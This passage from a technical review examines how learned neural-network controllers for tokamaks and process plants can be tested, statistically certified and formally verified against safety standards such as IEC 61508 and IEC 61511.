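| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to a function the plant needs no more than once a year. Suppose one accident in 500 years is acceptable. If a conventional controller lets the plant reach the interlock's threshold once in ten years, the interlock can be allowed to fail at most 1 time in 50, which is SIL 1. If a learned controller does so once a year, the limit is 1 time in 500, which is SIL 2. The learned controller therefore affects the design of the safety system even when it has no safety role itself.

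The calculation assumes that the controller and the interlock fail independently. Suppose that 5% of the yearly emergencies come from a faulty sensor that both of them use, and that the interlock never works in those cases. The expected accident rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002 ≈ 0.052 per year,

or one accident every 19 years instead of every 500. A better interlock program would hardly change this result, but a separate sensor would. This is why the standards put so much weight on independence.

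### Why a learned controller gets no credit

A safety case usually gives a learned controller no credit for reducing risk. One reason, which applies to any controller, is that a controller cannot count as protection against a hazard caused by its own failure. Even where an ordinary control system does provide separate protection, IEC 61511 limits the credit to a tenfold reduction in risk unless the system meets the standard.

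Neural networks are also hard to fit to the standards, under which software should have a written specification, evidence that it implements each part of that specification, and strict control of changes. Nobody can identify which weights in a network implement a particular limit, and retraining changes many weights at once. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

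ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more detailed than earlier guidance. It classifies AI by its role, from AI inside a safety function to AI that cannot affect one. A learned controller backed by an independent interlock falls between these cases, because it does not perform the safety function but can change how often that function has to act. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to turn such guidance into requirements.

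Under this approach, engineers can use a learned controller without proving that it is safe, as long as the rest of the system would be safe without it. This works well for a cooling system or a distillation column, but is harder for a large tokamak, where the last line of protection is a controlled disruption and the machine can withstand only a limited number of them.

### Needless trips

Every protection system sometimes stops a healthy plant. The EXL-50U test had 42 correctly detected disruptions and 18 false alarms. Acting on every alarm would have been worthwhile if the loss prevented by mitigating each disruption was more than 18/42, or about 43%, of the loss from a needless shutdown.

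On a machine where only 5% of discharges disrupt, the same alarm would catch about 41 disruptions and raise 157 false alarms per 1,000 discharges. To be worthwhile, each mitigation would have to prevent at least 3.8 times the harm that a needless trip causes. The alarm could still meet that threshold on ITER, where a bad disruption might require long repairs. But ITER's injectors need up to 30 minutes to form new pellets, and each needless injection would add to the wear on the machine.

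A staged response reduces these drawbacks. The control system can first limit the policy's commands, then switch to a fallback controller, then start a planned shutdown, and inject pellets only if these steps fail. Each step needs its own threshold, set to trigger it early enough to leave time for the next one. If the plasma changes quickly, there may be time for only one or two steps.

### Operators who lose practice

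Human operators are the final safeguard on slow plants, but automation can weaken their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 that when a machine handles all the routine work, operators get less practice, yet they have to take over in the most difficult situations. An operator who has watched a learned controller run a distillation column for a year may not know how the column behaves under manual control, especially if the controller has kept it in conditions that people never used.

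For now, operators of experimental tokamaks still get practice with conventional control, because conventional controllers start every discharge and engineers maintain them. A plant that runs under a learned controller all year would have to schedule that practice, with periods of conventional control and simulator exercises that begin from the states in which the policy is most likely to fail. Operators also need to know what the policy was doing just before it failed. They would learn more from a display of the plant's remaining margin, such as the distance to the edge of the fallback controller's recoverable region, than from the policy's raw commands.

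On a tokamak, people can do little once an instability has started. They act earlier, by choosing the plasma, setting the alarm thresholds and deciding whether the policy should run at all.

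## Testing and proving that a controller stays within limits

Before operators let a policy run, they need evidence that it will stay within the plant's limits. Trials on the machine give the most direct evidence, but operators can rarely run enough of them to reveal an uncommon failure. Searches for failures in simulation, statistical certificates and mathematical proofs can cover many more cases, but they depend on a model of the plant.

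### Counting trials

If a policy fails with probability p in each discharge, the chance of n discharges in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, a controller that has run ten discharges without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. After a large number n of discharges without a failure, this upper limit is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 discharges. A single failure raises the number required by almost 60%.

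| Failure rate to rule out | Discharges needed with no failure | Discharges needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ITER's budget for disruptions) | 29 | 46 |
| 1% (ITER's budget for vertical displacement events) | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Published tests include far fewer runs than the lower rows of the table require. Xing and colleagues reported just over ten discharges with their vertical controller on EXL-50U. Subbotin and colleagues based their error statistics for DIII-D on 11 discharges. Even if none of those counted as a failure, a failure rate as high as 24% would still be possible.

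Counting discharges also makes short tests look stronger than they are. The six HL-3 runs, for example, total about one second. If failures occur at a constant rate, one second without any is consistent with a rate of up to three per second. The distillation column's 840 hours are much better evidence, but even with no dangerous failure they would rule out only rates above one per 280 hours. Ruling out rates above 10⁻⁵ per hour, the loosest target in the safety standards, would take 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

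The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and represent future use. Suppose that 30 discharges took place on three days, and that success depends mainly on the condition of the wall that day. The discharges then count as only about three independent trials, so a failure rate as high as 63% remains possible. Thirty repeats of one easy plasma shape are also weak evidence of how the controller will handle a harder one. If engineers adjust the policy after a failure, as Wang and Wang did on EAST, the count of trials restarts at zero.

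### Variation between training runs

The count of tests also has to start again after retraining, because training uses random starting weights and simulated conditions, so the same recipe produces a different policy each time. Tracey and colleagues trained five policies with each of four recipes for the snowflake plasma. The table gives their average errors in simulation, with 95% confidence intervals.

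| Recipe | Plasma current error (%) | Boundary error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.85 ± 1.71 | 1.12 ± 1.46 | 0.67 ± 0.49 |
| Default, then more of the same | 0.50 ± 0.42 | 0.72 ± 0.16 | 0.54 ± 0.11 |
| Default, then strict X-point reward | 0.72 ± 0.62 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Strict X-point reward throughout | 6.14 ± 4.60 | 4.54 ± 3.27 | 1.20 ± 1.10 |

With the default reward, the interval for the boundary error is wider than the average error. An error cannot be negative, so the interval probably reflects one or two bad runs. For example, four policies with an error of 0.6 cm and one with 3.2 cm would give 1.12 ± 1.44 cm, almost exactly the published figure. Even if one training run produced a good policy, retraining the same way might produce a bad one.

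A second phase of training made the results much more consistent, so engineers can improve a training method's repeatability as well as its average performance. Five runs are still too few to rule out an occasional bad one. If 5% of runs produce a bad policy, there is a 77% chance that none of the five will.

Retraining is sometimes unavoidable. On DIII-D, for example, each policy works with only one wiring arrangement, so a change in wiring requires retraining. It is safest to freeze a policy's weights once it has passed its tests, and to test any retrained version as a new controller.

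Average scores can hide occasional failures. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained policies to move DIII-D plasmas between different shapes. In one version, the network was also trained to estimate the plasma's shape error. Removing this extra task left the average reward unchanged at about 0.41, but the standard deviation of episode length rose from 0.7 to 21 steps because some episodes ended early.

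### Making rare failures common

A simulator can run far more trials than a real machine. Sorokin and colleagues need 10 to 15 minutes on 30 processor cores to test a policy on 120 plasma shapes, so 3,000 runs would take about four to six hours. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take six to nine months at that speed.

Rare-event simulation shortens this by making failures frequent and then correcting for the change. Suppose that sudden upward displacements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and that the controller cannot recover from more than 2 cm, as in the earlier example with a 1 ms delay. Only about 1 disturbance in 32,000 is that large. In *importance sampling*, engineers draw displacements x from a different distribution q, here one centred on 2 cm, so that half of the runs fail. They then give each failure a weight of

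w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p is the real distribution. A failure at exactly 2 cm counts as only 0.00034 of a failure. With 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need about 7 million runs for the same precision.

Another method, *splitting*, suits failures that build up gradually, such as a growing oscillation. Engineers save the state of each run in which the plasma drifts past a first height, restart many copies from those states, and count how many reach a second height. If one run in ten reaches each new height, the probability of reaching the third is 1 in 1,000, but each stage only has to produce events with a probability of 1 in 10.

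Both methods give the failure rate for the assumed disturbances. If the standard deviation in the importance-sampling example is 0.6 cm instead of the assumed 0.5 cm, the true rate is almost 14 times the estimate. Operators rarely know the size of rare disturbances that accurately.

### Searching for the worst case

Engineers can also look for failures without estimating how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses the simulated disturbances and scores higher when they cause a failure, especially if they are likely to happen. Engineers can study each failure it finds and add it to the training conditions.

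Even a crude search can find a failure. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares verification programs on simulated plants with neural-network controllers. One plant, a simplified airplane, broke a limit within seven control steps when every uncertain quantity started at its highest value, and one program confirmed this in two seconds. However, a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

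Testing should include a separate search for the small input errors that most affect a policy's commands, because random noise is a weak test of sensitivity to such errors. If all 92 of the TCV policy's measurements influenced a command equally, random errors would largely cancel out. Errors of the same size that all pushed the command in one direction would change it about 9.6 (√92) times as much as random ones.

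A calibration error can affect many of a tokamak's magnetic probes at once, even though nobody expects an attacker to tamper with them. In one DIII-D discharge, the X-point was further off target than in either of Sorokin and colleagues' simulators. They suggest that a systematic offset in the raw magnetic readings may be the cause. The conventional reconstruction program's calibration absorbs such an offset, but the policy uses the readings directly.

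### Broken sensors

Sensors also fail outright. *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, a 2022 paper, tested a network that estimates the plasma's shape but does not control it. Setting the reading from one of its 75 magnetic probes to zero roughly doubled most errors, and for many quantities the largest 10% of errors were at least 2 to 3 cm. Operators could probably tolerate errors of this size, but would have to keep the plasma further from the wall.

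That network had trained with only 1% of its magnetic inputs missing. Sorokin and colleagues hid each of 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30% in every training episode. They then tested the policy in simulation without the 33 sensors that were out of use on DIII-D. Its boundary error averaged 4.1 cm over 120 shapes, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained with exactly those 33 missing and 5.4 cm for one trained with 10% of its sensors hidden.

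Hiding half of the sensors gave a slightly lower average boundary error, 3.9 cm, but this policy lost the diverted shape completely in some cases. The standard deviation of its X-point error was 15.4 cm, compared with 1.6 cm for the policy trained at 30%. A designer who chose by average boundary error would have picked the less reliable policy.

These tests cover fairly mild faults. Engineers identify the missing sensors before the discharge, and the control program replaces each one's reading with its average value throughout. A probe that drifts or sticks at an extreme reading could be more harmful, but Sorokin and colleagues leave failures during a discharge to future work. They ran the policy in two DIII-D discharges, and the plasma kept its diverted shape in both. By the arithmetic above, two successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%.

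### Certificates from other policies

Conformal methods turn past results into a probability guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose engineers have recorded the largest boundary error in each of 99 discharges. If the next discharge comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

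The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. It fails if the machine changes over time or if an engineer selects the next case because it looks promising.

Jang and colleagues applied the idea to whole policies in DEPLOY-RL, a method for deciding whether to use a trained policy in a continuous industrial process. They tested it in simulation on the papermaking line and chemical plant described earlier. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the operating conditions that the plant's operators specify. The method has four steps:

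1. Test the policy in simulated conditions with different amounts of sensor noise, delay and drift. A statistical model selects conditions that are close to the boundary between success and failure, poorly understood, or likely in operation.
2. Use a neural network to turn the results into a predicted risk r between 0 and 1.
3. Compare the network's predictions with the true results for 500 other policies. An unsafe policy scores 1 − r and a safe one scores 0. Take the 451st smallest score as a margin q.
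4. Deploy the policy if r + q is at most 0.05, and reject it if r is above 0.05. Otherwise abstain and use a conventional controller.

The search in the first step took 152 simulations per policy, compared with 280 to 320 for two of the alternatives. Across both plants, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, and the method gave a definite answer for 88.6% of candidates. For the best competing method, these figures were 8.6% and 79.8%. The option to abstain mattered most, since the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4% without it.

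The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits to 10% the chance that a candidate is both unsafe and deployed. If the method deployed half of all candidates, one in five of the deployed policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If 10% of candidates were unsafe, deploying every candidate would also satisfy it. A policy that passes may still fail in up to 5% of conditions, which is too often for many tokamak limits.

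The results also depend on how closely the real conditions match the specified ones. When the two differed by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but it requires fresh results from the new conditions.

A similar certificate for a tokamak would need hundreds of trained policies for calibration. Training one policy in the EXL-50U simulator takes 30 to 40 minutes, so training 500 would take about two weeks on one graphics card. For TCV, each policy takes one to three days even with thousands of simulations in parallel, so 500 would take between one and four years.

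### Proofs for a network in a feedback loop

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every case in a defined set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the plant and its controller together as

x_(t+1) = x_t + (F(x_t) + B·u(x_t) + ε)·δ.

Here x is the state of the plant, F the plant's own dynamics, u the neural network, B the effect of the commands, ε a bounded disturbance and δ the time step. The aim is to prove that the plant cannot reach an unsafe state within T steps from any starting state in a given set, under any permitted disturbance.

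Calculating the exact set of reachable states is usually impossible, so verification programs calculate a larger set that certainly contains it. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the plant is safe. If it contains any, the result is inconclusive, because the plant might never reach those states.

The extra size tends to grow with every step. If the unstable plasma has γ = 400 per second and the controller commands −Kz with K = 800, the displacement shrinks by 4% in each 0.1 ms step. A crude program might track only the range of possible heights, and not how the command depends on the height. It then has to allow for the worst drift, 4%, and the worst command, 8%, in the same direction, so its computed range grows by 12% per step.

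| Time | Largest real displacement | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 1 ms | 0.66 mm | 3.1 mm |
| 2 ms | 0.44 mm | 9.6 mm |
| 3 ms | 0.29 mm | 30 mm |
| 3.5 ms | 0.24 mm | 53 mm |

After 3.5 ms the plasma has almost settled on its target, but the bound has passed the wall, 5 cm away. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early verification methods often had large errors of this general kind.

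Newer programs track how the quantities depend on one another. Akinwande and colleagues' program, CLIPPER, calculates linear bounds that link each later state to the starting state. Where these bounds are too loose, it splits the set of states, or the input range of an individual neuron, into smaller parts and checks each separately. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead combines a forward calculation from the starting states with a backward one.

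### How large a system the programs can handle

CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 standard problems, more than any of the five programs that Akinwande and colleagues compared it with. It proved six of the eight properties that hold and calculated the reachable states for four that do not hold. The largest plant it handled had 12 state variables, and the longest run had 50 steps. None of the programs that could attempt the drone and spacecraft docking problems solved them.

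In July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported a better result for the drone. Two programs verified it in continuous time, whereas Akinwande and colleagues had used discrete time steps. One program took 33 seconds, and the other, which divided the starting states into 1,024 parts, took almost an hour. No program solved the docking task, although its plant has only four state variables and simulations looked stable. Overall, the programs solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though one had become much faster.

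The networks in these problems have at most 1,000 neurons, 12 inputs and 6 outputs, while the first TCV policy has 266,280 parameters, 92 sensor inputs and 19 outputs. But network size is not the main obstacle. One of the DIII-D policies has a single hidden layer of 256 neurons, and programs that check networks in isolation can handle much larger ones.

The plant is harder to include in a proof. A proof for TCV would need equations that link the state of the plasma to all 92 measurements, and the simulator has to solve for the plasma's full shape at every step. Even the reduced magnetic model of EXL-50U has 40 variables. The high control rate adds to the difficulty, since 50 steps cover only 5 ms on TCV. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps explain why most verification programs failed on a pole-balancing task with 50 commands per second. One program succeeded, but only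 after the range of each starting value was reduced to 40% of its original size.

### Avoiding the long calculation

Engineers can sometimes prove safety for all time by checking a single step. They look for a function V of the state that is small near the target and decreases at every step inside some region. A plant that starts below a given value of V then stays below it. In the plasma example, V = z² works because each step multiplies V by 0.96² ≈ 0.92. This holds up to a height of 1.5 cm, where the controller reaches full power.

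For a neural network, a verification program has to prove that V decreases at every state in the region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of the leading programs for such proofs. Finding V is difficult for a plant with many variables, so Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller together with a function used to prove that its trajectories converge. They note that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

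The way a controller is trained can also make a proof easier. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. A program took 412 seconds to verify a policy from standard reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026) describes a way to repair controllers that have an exact equivalent in simple logic circuits. When a proof fails, the method uses the failed calculation to work out a local change to the circuit. A local change is attractive for a controller that has already passed other tests, because retraining could change its behaviour everywhere.

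Like the filter certificates discussed earlier, a proof covers only the modelled plant, and a small modelling choice can change the result. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, three programs modelled the command as changing every 0.05 seconds and proved that a controller moves a pendulum into its safe range in time. A fourth modelled the command as changing continuously and found that the same controller fails.

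### Can anyone certify a learned policy?

Critics of learned control begin with the lack of proof that a controller will stay within limits. Schoellig and colleagues warn that the scale and opacity of modern learning methods make verification harder. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial states that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot provide. On this view, a policy with an excellent record may still respond badly to a combination of readings that nobody has tried.

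Defenders of reinforcement-learning controllers reply that conventional controllers also rely on approximations. Subbotin and colleagues point out that traditional shape control uses linearised models, which are accurate only near the plasma for which engineers derived them. Accidents also happen under conventional control, and control errors have caused some of JET's disruptions.

Engineers can calculate stability margins for a linear controller, such as how much delay it can tolerate. In the plasma example, where the growth rate is 400 per second, a controller with a gain of 800 stays stable with a delay of up to 1.5 ms. Engineers can calculate similar margins for a neural network by treating it as linear near one state, but the result does not cover large displacements. The linear controller's margins also stop applying once the coils reach full power.

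How opaque a policy is depends partly on its design. Sorokin and colleagues' policy can output an estimate of the plasma's shape error. In recorded discharges, this estimate differed from a conventional reconstruction by 1.2 to 1.4 cm on average. They also calculated which sensors influence the estimate most, and found them clustered near the points that define the shape and near the inner wall. This sensor analysis helps engineers recognise a policy that relies on the wrong signals, but it does not limit what the policy will command.

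The defenders' better argument is that a power plant could confine its policy to a tested range and treat anything outside it as a fault. This makes the problem smaller, but performance can vary widely within a range. In simulation, Sorokin and colleagues' policy had a boundary error of 2.0 cm for a typical shape and up to 5.2 cm for extreme ones, while the X-point error rose from 1.7 to 8.2 cm. The permitted range therefore has to be narrower than the training range, and tests have to determine its limits.

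The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Eleven numbers describe the target shape for that policy, so testing every combination of their highest and lowest values would take 2,048 cases, many of them physically impossible. A plant that moves between only five shapes has 20 possible transitions. Showing a failure rate below 1% for each transition would take about 6,000 runs in total, which is practical in a fast simulator but hardly practical on a tokamak.

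On present evidence, the critics are right about complete magnetic controllers, because verification programs cannot yet handle plants of that size. Their objection is weaker for a small plant with a good model, because proofs already exist for such plants. The comparison with conventional control also leaves out operating history. De Vries and colleagues' survey of JET covers 22,243 discharges under conventional control, while the published tests of learned magnetic controllers number in the dozens. A policy with frozen weights and a narrow operating range could build a comparable record, because every discharge would then be a representative trial.
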